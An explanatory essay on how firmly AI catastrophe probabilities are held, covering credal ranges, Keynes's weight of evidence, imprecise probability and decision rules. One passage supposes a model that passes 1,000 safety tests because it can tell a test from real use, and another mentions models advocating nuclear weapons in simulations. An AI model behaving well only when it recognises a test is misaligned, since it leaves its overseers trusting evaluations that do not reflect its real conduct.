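# Credal ranges, resilience and second-order uncertainty in AI risk estimates

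## What a single probability leaves out

People who work on artificial intelligence often state the risk of an AI catastrophe as a single probability, informally called p(doom). The catastrophe is usually human extinction, though Scribner noted in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that some people also count the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society. A probability alone does not show how strongly the person holds it. One researcher may say 10% after years of study and expect to keep saying 10%, while another says 10% as a first guess and would not be surprised to say 30% next year. Their estimates differ in firmness, an everyday word for how strongly someone holds an estimate, however that is measured.

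A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. A credence stated as one number, such as 10%, is a point estimate. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) treats a point estimate as a statement of what a person believes, given what they know, and recommends comparing it with a familiar chance event. For example, someone with a 10% credence in a catastrophe considers it about as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten.

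### Two coins

Suppose a person has tossed coin A thousands of times, and it came up heads about half the time. She has never tossed coin B, and she doesn't know whether it is biased or in which direction. Her credence that coin A will land heads on the next toss should be 50%, because of all those tosses. Her credence for coin B should arguably be 50% too, because nothing she knows favors heads over tails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses a similar pair of coins to show that very different bodies of evidence can lead to the same number.

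The difference appears once she starts tossing. In an example on the reference site Effective Altruism Concepts, each coin lands heads four times in a row, which should change her credence about coin B a good deal and her credence about coin A hardly at all. Suppose her record for coin A was 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, and that before any tosses of either coin she thought every possible bias equally likely. By Laplace's rule of succession, her credence in heads on the next toss is then the number of heads so far plus one, divided by the number of tosses plus two. After four more heads, that is 5,005/10,006 for coin A, or 50.02%, and 5/6 for coin B, or about 83%.

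She does not know coin B's bias, so she does not know which probability is the right one to use. This is second-order uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the right probability rather than about the event. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) describes it as uncertainty about which of several probability models fits the world. She has almost no second-order uncertainty about coin A, but she still cannot predict its next toss. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) makes the same point with two urns of colored balls, and notes that it can seem "strange, and even awkward" to call uncertainty itself more or less certain.

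The standard theory of rational choice treats the two coins alike for a bet on a single toss, since each offers an even chance. But suppose she may watch one toss and then bet on the next. She will still win half the time with coin A. With coin B, she can bet on whichever side came up first, and on the same assumption about biases she should expect to win two times in three. The untested coin is then the better bet, because she can learn about its bias from the first toss.

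### Two advisers

Suppose two advisers to a government each put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and the catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units. Adviser A expects that nothing she learns in the next two years will change her estimate. Adviser B thinks there is a 20% chance that in two years he will put the probability at 30%, and an 80% chance that he will put it at 5%.

Adviser B's possible future estimates still average 10%:

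0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 6% + 4% = 10%

The forecaster's possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 10%, his estimate today. If he expected them to average 15%, he would already have reason to think 10% too low, and he should say 15% now. He thinks his estimate will probably fall, but the likely fall is only 5 percentage points and the unlikely rise is 20, so the two balance once weighted by their probabilities.

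The expected loss is therefore 10 units by either adviser's estimate, so a government that must make a final decision today and cares only about expected loss should pay up to 10 units for a measure that removes the risk entirely. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives the general reason. The best action under expected utility, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability, depends on a single set of probabilities for the outcomes. Even models that track second-order uncertainty typically average it away when they are used to choose an action.

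Public arguments about AI risk already use point estimates in this way. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) set out a case for bringing mathematicians into AI safety: if they could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation, one thousandth of the world's population. In the same post, Gowers called himself "far too uncertain" to argue for any particular position on the risk, but the calculation does not depend on that uncertainty.

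Adviser A's steadiness is also ambiguous. Like the person with coin A, she may have studied the question so thoroughly that little could surprise her. Or she may know very little and expect to learn nothing useful within two years, perhaps because the decisive evidence will come only from systems that nobody has built yet. She would predict the same future estimate in both cases, but a government would probably want to know which was true.

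### Chance in the world and ignorance in the head

Risk analysts distinguish aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) explains the difference with a coin that someone has tossed only a few times. They can learn more about the coin's bias by tossing it again, but even if they knew for certain that it was fair, they could not predict the next toss.

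People use the same numbers to express uncertainty from randomness and from ignorance. In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist* (2024), the statistician David Spiegelhalter describes asking someone for the probability that a coin will land heads, and being told 50–50. He then flips the coin, looks at it, covers it and asks again. Most people hesitate and then repeat the answer, although the only uncertainty left is their own ignorance. *It's all in your head* (2026) concludes that degrees of belief can describe uncertainty from either source.

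Most practical questions mix chance and ignorance. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Andrew Lohn (2026) imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The roll is down to chance, but you are also ignorant of what is on the three hidden sides. If you take the visible sides as a fair sample, you will put the probability of a star at one in three, but the proportion of stars could be as low as one in six or as high as four in six. Here the line between chance and ignorance is clear, because you could pick up the die and count the stars.

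A probability is harder to interpret when it refers to a one-off event, which has no repeated cases to count, partly because people have long disagreed about what a probability describes. *Probability is in the Mind* illustrates the disagreement with a coin that you know is biased, though you don't know which way. Someone who thinks of probability as a state of mind will say that heads has a 50% probability, while someone who thinks of it as a long-run frequency will refuse to, since this coin would not land heads half the time. For a single case there are more than two interpretations, and *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) reviews nine that might lie behind a statement about one person's risk.

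Even plentiful medical data may not settle a patient's risk. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) points out that a patient belongs to many groups at once, each with its own level of risk, and that valid methods can give very different figures for the same patient. The patient may have no unique "true" risk. Spiegelhalter accepts talk of "the" probability for dice, roulette wheels and a few natural processes, but argues that nearly everywhere else our judgments are not estimates of a true probability.

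Spiegelhalter uses a theorem by the Italian actuary Bruno de Finetti to explain why it seems so natural to speak of a coin's unknown chance of heads. If you think that the order of heads and tails in a series of tosses makes no difference to how probable the series is, you should act as if the coin had a fixed but unknown chance of heads, and spread your credence over the values it might take. The theorem applies only to a series of events, and the end of humanity is not part of one.

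For such an event, second-order uncertainty has to be understood differently, as uncertainty about the credence you would hold with better evidence or more thought. On this reading, Adviser B's 30% and 5% are credences he may come to hold, and he does not need to suppose that either matches a chance in the world.

### Why AI catastrophe is a hard case

There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. Some rare events can still be estimated from smaller, more common ones. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast AI with asteroids, where astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to large ones. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, thinks deaths already caused by AI can't be used in the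 same way, because there have been too few to establish a trend and any trend would describe current technology, while the worry is about systems that do not exist yet.

The outcome of a single event also can't show what its probability was. A weather forecaster can check whether it rained on about 70% of the days for which she said 70%. The usual way to test a forecast is to define the event, set a deadline and wait. The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, calls this "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is the death of everyone. Even survival would be only slight evidence for an estimate of 0.1% over one of 10%, because the first gave survival a 99.9% chance and the second gave it a 90% chance.

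Statements about firmness are even harder to check. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains that we observe outcomes but never the probabilities behind them, so no scoring rule can guarantee that a forecaster does best by reporting her second-order uncertainty honestly. If adviser B does move to 5%, we can observe the move but cannot confirm that it brought him nearer the truth.

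Estimates of AI risk also depend heavily on theory. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they draw on judgments about how fast AI will develop, how hard it will be to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, how well governments will cope, and how things might fail. There is no standard method for combining these judgments. Experiments can supply frequencies for parts of the question, but these may be a poor guide to the overall risk. Lohn gives the example of an analysis in which AI models advocate using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. Experts would still not know how real crises will develop, or how far leaders will defer to an AI system's advice.

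Lohn also shows that two forecasters can give the same probability even if one has far less evidence than the other. He divides a forecaster's confidence into three shares that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. The probability is the first share divided by the sum of the first two. A forecaster with shares of 0.25, 0.75 and 0 gives a probability of 25%, but so does one with shares of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, who has almost no evidence either way. A policymaker who hears "25%" from both cannot tell them apart.

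Surveying more people does not show how sure each of them is. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reanalyzed a survey of 1,321 AI researchers in which the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. That range measures disagreement between researchers, each of whom could have been quite sure of their own figure. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models and asked each for a 90% interval around its probability. The median estimate was 10%, though Kauk warns that the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and probably echo published polls. Setting the models to reason at maximum rather than medium effort barely changed their estimates but raised the upper end of the interval by 2.7 percentage points on average, an effect that the point estimates alone would not have shown.

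### Five ways to report firmness

Some people already avoid giving a bare point, as Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic did in 2026 when, in a post that Harford quotes, he put the risk at ">10% within the next decade". "More than 10%" leaves open how much more, and how easily he would change his mind. Forecasters and analysts have five main ways to be more explicit:

- They can give a credal range, which is a lower and an upper probability, such as 5% to 30%.
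- They can give a distribution over probabilities, which shows how much credence they place on each possible value of the right probability.
- They can describe the weight of evidence, the economist John Maynard Keynes's term for how much relevant evidence an estimate rests on, whichever way that evidence points.
- They can state an expected update, which is the average size of the change they expect in their own estimate by a given date or after given evidence.
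- They can attach a confidence rating, as intelligence services do, to describe the basis of the judgment.

People disagree about whether any of these improves a decision or merely renames a guess. Critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor consider the original 10% a guess already, and it is hard to see how a guess about that guess would be an improvement. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman replied to them that probabilities for rare or unique events can be useful for policy. Her reply defends the 10%, but to defend adding a statement of how firm it is, someone has to show a decision that the statement would change.

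*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* suggests that second-order uncertainty bears on whether to act on the present estimate or wait for more information. If the government can wait two years, it has reason to consider how its advisers differ, because B expects to learn something in that time and A does not. It then has to decide how far to trust B's forecast of his own future opinions, which is itself a judgment without a long track record.

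## Keynes's weight of evidence

Adviser A, who expects to keep saying 10%, may know a great deal about AI risk or almost nothing. John Maynard Keynes gave a way to describe that difference in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). He treated probability as a relation between a conclusion and the relevant evidence, and this probability depends on the balance between favorable and unfavorable evidence. In chapter 6, "The Weight of Arguments", he added a separate quantity called weight, which depends on the total amount of relevant evidence. Many later writers call it the weight of evidence.

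In Keynes's view, new relevant evidence always adds weight, whether it raises a probability, lowers it or leaves it unchanged. Suppose an analyst puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%, then reads one study that worries her and another that reassures her just as much. Her estimate is still 10%, but it has more weight because it rests on two more studies. Keynes wrote metaphorically that weight measures the sum of the favorable and unfavorable evidence, while probability measures the difference.

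Keynes denied that an estimate with more weight is "more likely to be right". If a body of evidence supports a probability of 10%, 10% is the correct figure on that evidence, however thin it is. Someone who knows more may correctly arrive at 30%, but that does not make the 10% estimate a mistake.

Statisticians also use "weight of evidence" in another sense, which I. J. Good surveyed in *Weight of Evidence*. The declassified paper *List of Properties* defines it as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. This ratio equals the odds on the hypothesis after the evidence divided by the odds before it. If the worrying study was ten times as likely to appear with a catastrophe coming as without one, it raises the analyst's odds from 1:9 to 10:9, a probability of about 53%. If the reassuring study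 has the opposite ratio, it returns her to 10%. In base-10 logarithms the two studies score +1 and −1, so Good's total is zero, while Keynes's weight has risen with each study.

### Keynes's doubts

At the start of his chapter on the weight of evidence, Keynes wrote, "I remain uncertain as to how much importance to attach to it", and he had two reasons for doubt.

Keynes's weight of evidence is difficult to measure. He thought we can always compare two weights if they concern the same conclusion and one body of evidence includes all of the other plus something more. An analyst who has read twenty studies has more weight behind her estimate than she had after the first nineteen. But there may be no way to compare the weight of her evidence with that of a colleague who has read twenty different studies, and a government's advisers will usually be in that position.

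Keynes was also unsure what weight is for. He found it plausible that a decision should take account of it, but he could not think of a clear example. He considered a rule that we should get all the information we can before acting, but at some point more information is not worth the trouble, and he saw no principle for finding that point. *On Keynes's conception of the Weight of Evidence* calls this the "stopping problem" and traces his hesitation to it. Later decision theorists compare the cost of more evidence with its decision value, meaning how much having it before deciding can be expected to improve the outcome. Weight alone does not determine that value, because it describes the evidence someone already has, and an adviser who knows very little may still have no useful study to commission.

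### Popper's paradox of ideal evidence

The philosopher Karl Popper thought the weight of evidence showed that probability could not be a degree of rational belief. In *A Third Note on Degree of Corroboration or Confirmation* (1958), he imagined that you know nothing about a penny, so your probability of heads on a future toss is one half. You then receive a report of a million tosses, with heads in 500,000 of them, give or take 20. Your probability is still one half. On the usual definition, evidence that leaves a probability unchanged is irrelevant to it. Popper called it "a little startling" that a million observations of the penny would then have no bearing on what you should believe about its next toss.

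In a letter quoted in *Bayesian issues in the 1950s* (Stigler, 2024), the statistician Jimmie Savage told Popper that he saw no paradox, and he answered by considering two tosses instead of one. If you have the report of the million tosses, your probability of two heads in a row should be 1/4. Without the report it should be higher, because a head on the first toss is some evidence that the penny favors heads. If you think every possible bias is equally likely, it is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. For three heads in a row, the probability is 1/8 with the report and 1/4 without it. Someone who gave 1/4 for two heads with an unfamiliar penny would be implying that she could learn nothing about the second toss from the first. So the million tosses do change what you believe, because they change how you should respond to further tosses, even though they don't change what you expect of the next one.

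Popper thought that anyone who answered him by adding a measure of weight or reliability alongside probability would be conceding that degrees of rational belief, unlike temperatures, do not lie on a single scale. He took the single scale to be the basic assumption of the theory. But Savage used only ordinary probabilities, which differ between the two states of knowledge as soon as you ask about more than one toss. Stigler argues that Popper had misunderstood his opponents, who reasoned with a whole distribution over the penny's possible biases, while he looked only at the distribution's average. Popper reprinted the argument the next year, essentially unchanged.

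### One success in ten, or a hundred in a thousand

The same distribution can show how much difference weight makes. Suppose someone is estimating how often a trial succeeds, and at first thinks every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After some trials, her beliefs about the rate follow a beta distribution. Its average is the figure that Laplace's rule of succession gives, as with the two coins, and its standard deviation measures how widely her beliefs are spread around that average.

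| Record so far | Estimate | Standard deviation | After one more success | After one more failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 success in 10 trials | 16.67% | 10.34 points | 23.08% | 15.38% |
| 100 successes in 1,000 trials | 10.08% | 0.95 points | 10.17% | 10.07% |

One more success moves her estimate by 6.4 percentage points after ten trials, about seventy times as much as the 0.09 points it moves after a thousand.

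The short record gives 16.67% rather than 10% because her starting assumption counts for as much as two extra trials, one of them a success. If she had instead begun with an average of 10% and given it only as much influence as a single trial, either record would leave her at exactly 10%. One more success would then take her to 17.5% after the short record and to 10.09% after the long one. Two people who give the same number with different firmness differ in the same way, and in this example anyone can calculate the difference.

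There are no trials of AI catastrophe to count, so the formula returns the starting assumption. Someone who began by treating every rate as equally likely would say 50% only because of that assumption. Someone whose estimate is 10% could say it carries as much weight as ten trials, but nobody has run those trials, so she would be describing her attitude. Savage's test also fails, because it needs a second toss and human extinction can happen only once. One can instead ask how the estimate would change after some other finding, such as a serious accident or a surprising test result. The philosopher Brian Skyrms developed this idea of stability under new information as resilience. But no rule like Laplace's determines how far an accident should move an estimate of extinction.

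The philosopher Henry Kyburg proposed a measure of weight that has the same problem. He used the width of the range of probabilities that the known statistics support, so a wider range means less weight. Peden (2018), who defends the measure in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*, subtracts the width from one so that a higher figure means more weight. A range of 47% to 53% gives a weight of 0.94, and a range of 0% to 100% gives a weight of zero. The ranges come from frequencies in some group of cases to which the event belongs. Unless someone finds such a group for AI catastrophe, the range stays at 0% to 100% and the weight stays at zero, however much people learn about AI in other ways.

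### When new evidence widens uncertainty

In science, more evidence usually makes an estimate firmer, but Keynes gave a case in which it makes an estimate less precise. A quantity might have any whole-number value from 5 to 9, with 5 the most probable, and new evidence rules out 6 and 7. The weight of evidence has increased, but the remaining values are further apart, and the best guess is now likely to be further off. The same can happen with a beta distribution. When the person with one success in ten trials sees another success, the standard deviation of her beliefs rises from 10.34 to 11.26 percentage points. Because she expected a failure, the success makes a wider range of success rates plausible.

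Some philosophers go further and argue that new evidence can reduce weight. Runde (1990), in *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments*, argued that it might show our evidence to be more limited than we had thought. Peden agrees, and gives the example of an urn with 100 tickets, 10 of them blue. If someone is about to draw a ticket and you know nothing else, the probability of blue is 10%. You then learn that the ticket will come from the top of the urn, where the share of blue tickets is somewhere between 20% and 100%. You know more about the draw, but you can no longer use the 10% and have only this wide range to replace it. By Peden's version of Kyburg's measure, the weight has dropped from 1 to 0.2. Peden also imagines learning that the studies behind a medicine were fraudulent and that nobody ran the tests. This evidence is relevant, but it takes away most of what you thought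 you knew.

Whether weight falls in such cases depends on which of Keynes's descriptions one follows. He introduced weight as a comparison between relevant knowledge and relevant ignorance, but he also defined it as the amount of relevant evidence. The amount can only grow as evidence accumulates, while knowledge relative to ignorance can shrink when someone discovers a gap. Runde preferred the relative reading, and Brekel (2022) defends it. It seems better for a government with two advisers, which would not want an adviser to sound surer each time she discovered something she had overlooked. But she then has to judge how much she does not know. *On Keynes's conception of the Weight of Evidence* argues that people can talk sensibly about such "unknown unknowns", but accepts that this gives them no rule for when to stop gathering information.

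The philosopher James Joyce offered a finer set of distinctions in *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005). He separated three aspects of a body of evidence:

- Its balance is how strongly it tells for or against a claim.
- Its weight is how much relevant evidence there is.
- Its specificity is how well it distinguishes the claim from the alternatives.

Joyce connected weight with how stable a person's beliefs are when more data arrive. He thought that when evidence is unspecific, because it is incomplete or open to several readings, people should often not give a precise probability.

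These distinctions help when new evidence should make people less sure, which could easily happen in AI safety. Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 safety tests, and its developers then discover that it can often tell a test from real use. They still have all their earlier results, plus one new fact, but they should be less sure how the model will behave in real use. The evidence is still plentiful and its balance is still reassuring. But it is much less specific than they had supposed, because both a safe model and one that behaves well only when it recognizes a test would pass. The developers can say all this without settling whether the weight fell. Joyce may not have wanted to leave that question open, since Peden counts him among those who implicitly reject Keynes's view that weight always rises with new relevant evidence.

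### What adds weight for AI risk

Evidence about AI catastrophe comes mostly from model evaluations, incidents, analogies and arguments, which can't be added up in a common unit. Evaluations are the most like the trials in the table. If a model takes a harmful action in 100 of 1,000 tests, its developers can be very firm about a 10% chance of harm in the next test of the same kind. How much weight this adds to an estimate of catastrophe depends on whether later systems will resemble this one and whether such harms could grow into a disaster, which developers can't find out by repeating the same test.

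Incidents at least come from real use, but titotal's doubts about extrapolating from deaths caused by AI apply to them too. Analogies are plentiful but unspecific. Humans displaced many other species, which suggests that more capable agents might displace humans, but humans have also learned to live with many dangerous technologies. Both comparisons are relevant, and someone has to judge how closely each one fits AI.

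Keynes's theory does not easily account for the effect of arguments. Keynes treats probability as a logical relation between evidence and conclusion, so an argument that only works out the consequences of known facts adds no evidence and no weight. Yet people who hear a good argument for the first time may change their estimates a great deal, because nobody sees all the consequences of what they know. An analyst with plenty of evidence can therefore still hold her estimate tentatively, because she has not finished thinking through what the evidence implies.

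Counting the relevant facts does not help either. Under Keynes's strict definition of relevance, a statement can be relevant because of something it implies, even if the whole statement leaves the probability unchanged. Peden describes a proof by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap that this definition makes almost any statement relevant to almost any other. For example, "there is a planet beyond Pluto" implies "there is a planet beyond Pluto or dark energy exists", and that weaker statement raises the probability that dark energy exists. By this standard, anyone could make a list of relevant facts about AI arbitrarily long.

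Sources that depend on one another, such as the 241 language models that Kauk questioned, also add less weight than the same number of independent sources would. Arguments can depend on one another through a shared assumption. Suppose ten arguments for an AI catastrophe all assume that advanced systems will pursue long-term goals of their own. An analyst gives this assumption a probability of 50%. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it is true and, for simplicity, at zero if it is false, so her overall estimate is 10%. The ten arguments describe different ways such systems could cause a catastrophe. They add weight to the 20%, and she may be very sure of it after studying them, but they give her no evidence about the assumption. Learning whether the assumption is true would still move her overall estimate to 20% or zero, even if she had read more arguments of the same kind.

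## Probability ranges and how to decide with them

Adviser B puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% and thinks that in two years he will say either 5% or 30%. He could tell the government "5% to 30%" instead of 10%. A credal range like this may sound more candid than a single number, but it is harder to interpret because people mean quite different things by it.

### What "5% to 30%" can mean

| What the speaker means | Does a single number follow? | What would narrow the range? |
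|---|---|---|
| The evidence allows any credence from 5% to 30% and favors none of them | No, because the credences have no weights | Evidence that rules some of them out |
| A better-informed estimate would fall between 5% and 30% | Yes, the average of the speaker's possible later estimates | The missing evidence, or more thought |
| The risk is 5% in one scenario and 30% in another | Only if someone gives each scenario a probability | Learning, or deciding, which scenario will happen |
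| The lowest expert says 5% and the highest says 30% | Only if someone chooses a way to combine the experts | Experts changing their minds, or a different choice of experts |
| The speaker declines to choose a number | Perhaps, if the speaker has one in mind | Asking again |

Adviser B is talking about his own later estimates. The government can work out his 10% if he adds that he thinks 5% is four times as likely as 30%. If he meant instead that the evidence favors no number in the range, he would have no single estimate, and using the midpoint, 17.5%, would add an opinion he does not hold.

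If a range gives the risk under different scenarios, the government may be able to choose between them. Suppose the risk is 5% with strict regulation and 30% without it, and the regulation causes the difference. Regulating would then cut the risk by 25 percentage points. A minister who thought the range only reflected ignorance about the risk might instead conclude that it was too early to act.

Combining experts' probabilities with a simple average can misrepresent even what the experts agree on. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy can be applied to two safeguards. One expert gives each safeguard a 1/3 chance of failing, another gives each a 2/3 chance, and both think the failures are independent. They put the chance that both safeguards fail at 1/9 and 4/9, which average 5/18. But the average chance of failure for each safeguard is 1/2, so if the failures were independent,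 the chance of both would be 1/4. The averaged opinion treats the failures as connected, although neither expert thinks they are.

If someone does mean a range of credences, *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* recommends comparing it with familiar chance events, as with a single credence. At 5% to 30%, the event is at least as likely as drawing a red ball from a bag of twenty balls with one red, and at most as likely as drawing one from a bag of twenty with six red.

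### Ellsberg's urn

The decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg made a well-known argument that a range is more than a single number someone has not managed to pin down. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), he looked for choices that reasonable people make on reflection and that no set of exact probabilities can explain. In his best-known case, an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and each of four bets pays $100 if it wins.

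| The bet wins on | Possible probabilities of winning | Lowest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred betting on red to betting on black, but preferred betting on black or yellow to betting on red or yellow. If they were maximizing their expected winnings, the first preference would mean they thought red more probable than black, and the second would mean the opposite, because yellow wins with either bet in the second pair. No single set of probabilities fits both preferences. But in each pair, the more popular bet is the one with the higher minimum probability of winning.

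Ellsberg tried his cases on leading theorists of the day. Some kept to the standard theory, but others violated its axioms and stood by their choices, including Jimmie Savage, who had written those axioms. A minority of people preferred the bets with unknown odds, and Ellsberg thought them no less reasonable.

The philosopher Katie Steele has pointed out that a range is not just an exact credence that people cannot find by introspection. If people had an exact credence in black, some number between 0 and 2/3 would fit their choices, and none does. Another possible explanation is that people suspect whoever offers the bet has fixed the urn against them. Someone with exact probabilities could make the popular choices for that reason.

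### Sets of probability functions

Imprecise probability theory represents a person's beliefs with a set of probability functions instead of a single one. A probability function gives an exact probability to every claim the person has a view on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee. Each member has an exact probability for every claim, and the committee as a whole represents one person's beliefs.

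The lower probability of a claim is the lowest that any member gives it, and the upper probability is the highest. If the committee's probabilities for a catastrophe run from 5% to 30%, its probabilities for no catastrophe must run from 70% to 95%. The two lower probabilities, 5% and 70%, add up to only 75%. One can treat the missing 25 percentage points as a measure of how much the evidence leaves unsettled. A single probability function leaves no such gap, because its probabilities for a claim and its denial always add up to 100%.

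The range summarizes the committee's views, but it can hide what the members agree on. Suppose every member thinks a new testing requirement would cut the risk by a fifth. The range would go from 5%–30% to 4%–24%. Someone who saw only these two overlapping ranges might doubt that the requirement would help, even though every member agrees it would.

Ranges can also be interpreted as prices. In de Finetti's theory, a credence of 70% in a claim means that 70 cents is your fair price for a ticket that pays one euro if the claim is true. You would buy the ticket for anything less and sell it for anything more. According to Wheeler's *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability*, C. A. B. Smith and Peter Williams independently extended this to two prices, a highest price for buying and a lowest price for selling. Peter Walley built a general theory on the idea in 1991. Someone whose range for a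 claim is 5% to 30% will pay up to 5 cents for the ticket and sell it for 30 cents or more. At prices in between, she need not do either. For the risk of human extinction from AI, the prices have to be hypothetical, because nobody could collect on the ticket.

When new evidence arrives, Bayes' rule updates each probability function in the set, and the results form the new set. This can widen the range even if the evidence is equally strong under every function. Suppose that, under each one, a worrying test result is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise. The result then triples the odds of catastrophe under each function. A probability of 5% rises to 13.6% and one of 30% rises to 56.3%, so the range widens from 25 percentage points to almost 43. A reassuring result of the same strength would instead lower the range to 1.7%–12.5%.

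### Whether to buy the safeguard

Suppose, as before, that a catastrophe would cost 100 units, and that the government can buy a safeguard that removes the whole risk for 15 units. With a single probability, it should buy the safeguard if that probability is above 15%. Adviser B's range extends both below and above 15%, so the decision depends on how the government uses the range.

| Rule | Probability used | Expected loss without the safeguard | Buy for 15? |
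|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 30% | 30 | Yes |
| Best case | 5% | 5 | No |
| Midpoint | 17.5% | 17.5 | Yes |
| B's own average | 10% | 10 | No |

The midpoint rule and B's own average both reduce the range to one number, but they give different numbers. B thinks he is much more likely to end up at the low end, and the midpoint doesn't reflect that.

Under the worst-case rule, the government chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. The rule is appealingly cautious, and it fits the popular choices in Ellsberg's urn. But it makes the decision depend entirely on the top of the range. If B widened his range to 5%–60% out of modesty, a government following this rule would be willing to pay twice as much for the safeguard, even though B had learned nothing new about AI.

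Ellsberg described people as acting "as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely" than their best estimates, not as simply assuming the worst. His rule takes a weighted average of the expected result on the best estimate and the worst expected result in the range. The more confident the person is in the best estimate, the more weight it gets. If B's best estimate is 10% and he gives it a weight of 80%, the expected loss is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14, and the government should not buy. At a weight of 70% the loss is 16, and it should buy. The decision changes at 75%. Two advisers with the same best estimate and the same range could therefore give opposite advice because one was more confident in the 10%.

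In 1982, Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed another way to take account of firmness. Each probability distribution in the set gets a degree of reliability, and the person drops those that are not reliable enough and applies the worst-case rule to the rest. If B drops everything above 14%, the government should not buy the safeguard, but if he keeps 16%, it should. The rule avoids giving a far-fetched probability the same influence as a well-supported one, but B has to decide where to set the reliability cutoff.

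Under a rule proposed by the philosopher Isaac Levi, an option is admissible if it has the highest expected value on at least one probability function in the set. Buying the safeguard is best at 30% and not buying is best at 5%, so both are admissible, and the government can choose between them on other grounds. This is different from being indifferent, because a government that thought the two options exactly equal at 15 units would buy if the price fell to 14, while under Levi's rule both options are still admissible at 14.

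Levi's rule and the worst-case rule can contradict each other. Wheeler gives an example from the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld, in which an event has a probability between 30% and 70%. One bet pays 1 if the event happens, another pays 1 if it does not, and a third option pays 0.4 for certain. Each bet has a lowest expected value of 0.3, so the worst-case rule selects the certain 0.4. But at any probability in the range, one of the two bets has an expected value of at least 0.5, so the certain payment is never the best option. Levi's rule therefore excludes it and allows either bet.

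However, these rules often lead to the same decision. If the safeguard cost 4 units, it would be worth buying at every probability in B's range, and at 35 units it would be worth buying at none of them. The government needs to choose between the rules only when the price is between 5 and 30 units, and a narrower probability range would make such a price less likely.

### Elga's case for single numbers

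The philosopher Adam Elga thinks that no satisfactory rule exists, and that a perfectly rational person would therefore never have a range. He begins with a case in which a range seems natural. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It would seem odd to have a credence of exactly 54% that the next object will be toothpaste, and more sensible to say something like 10% to 80%. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, then offers two bets on a claim, one straight after the other:

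- Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Anyone who takes both bets is certain to gain $5. Someone with a single credence might refuse one of them but never both, because she would refuse bet A only if her credence were at least 60% and bet B only if it were at most 40%. Someone with a range of 10% to 80% seems free to refuse either bet, since each has a negative expected value somewhere in the range. She could therefore refuse both and gain nothing, even though she knew in advance that she would be offered both.

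A defender of ranges might reply that she should use the midpoint, 45%. Elga answers that she would then value a ticket that pays $100 on toothpaste at exactly $45, and it is hard to see how evidence that cannot justify a precise credence could justify a precise price. A defender might also reply that someone who has refused bet A must take bet B, to avoid an irrational sequence of choices. But if she cares only about money, bet B offers her the same payoffs after she refuses bet A as it would if bet A had never existed, so Elga sees no reason why her past choice should matter.

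In *Unsharp sharpness*, Sahlin and Weirich defended the worst-case rule by supposing that the person looks ahead. She knows that if she takes bet A, she will want bet B as well, because having both guarantees $5. If she refuses bet A, she will also refuse bet B and gain nothing, so she takes both. Elga accepted this argument and, in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, withdrew his claim that the worst-case rule allows a person to refuse both bets in this situation.

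Looking ahead is harder for a government when different people make its decisions. Suppose one ministry is considering a policy that gains 4 units if there is no AI catastrophe and loses 16 if there is one. Another is considering a policy that loses 3 units if there is no catastrophe and gains 17 if there is one. Together the policies gain 1 unit in either case. But with a probability range of 5% to 30% for catastrophe, each policy's worst expected result is −2, so each ministry would reject its own policy if it applied the worst-case rule. If the ministries had shared any single probability, at least one policy would have gone ahead.

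In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that someone with imprecise probabilities can still make reasonable sequences of decisions. They think a rule can be legitimate even if it permits refusing both bets. Wheeler makes a similar point about the theory of two prices, which requires avoiding a certain loss but allows passing up a certain gain. Elga finds this implausible but admits he has no further argument against someone who accepts it.

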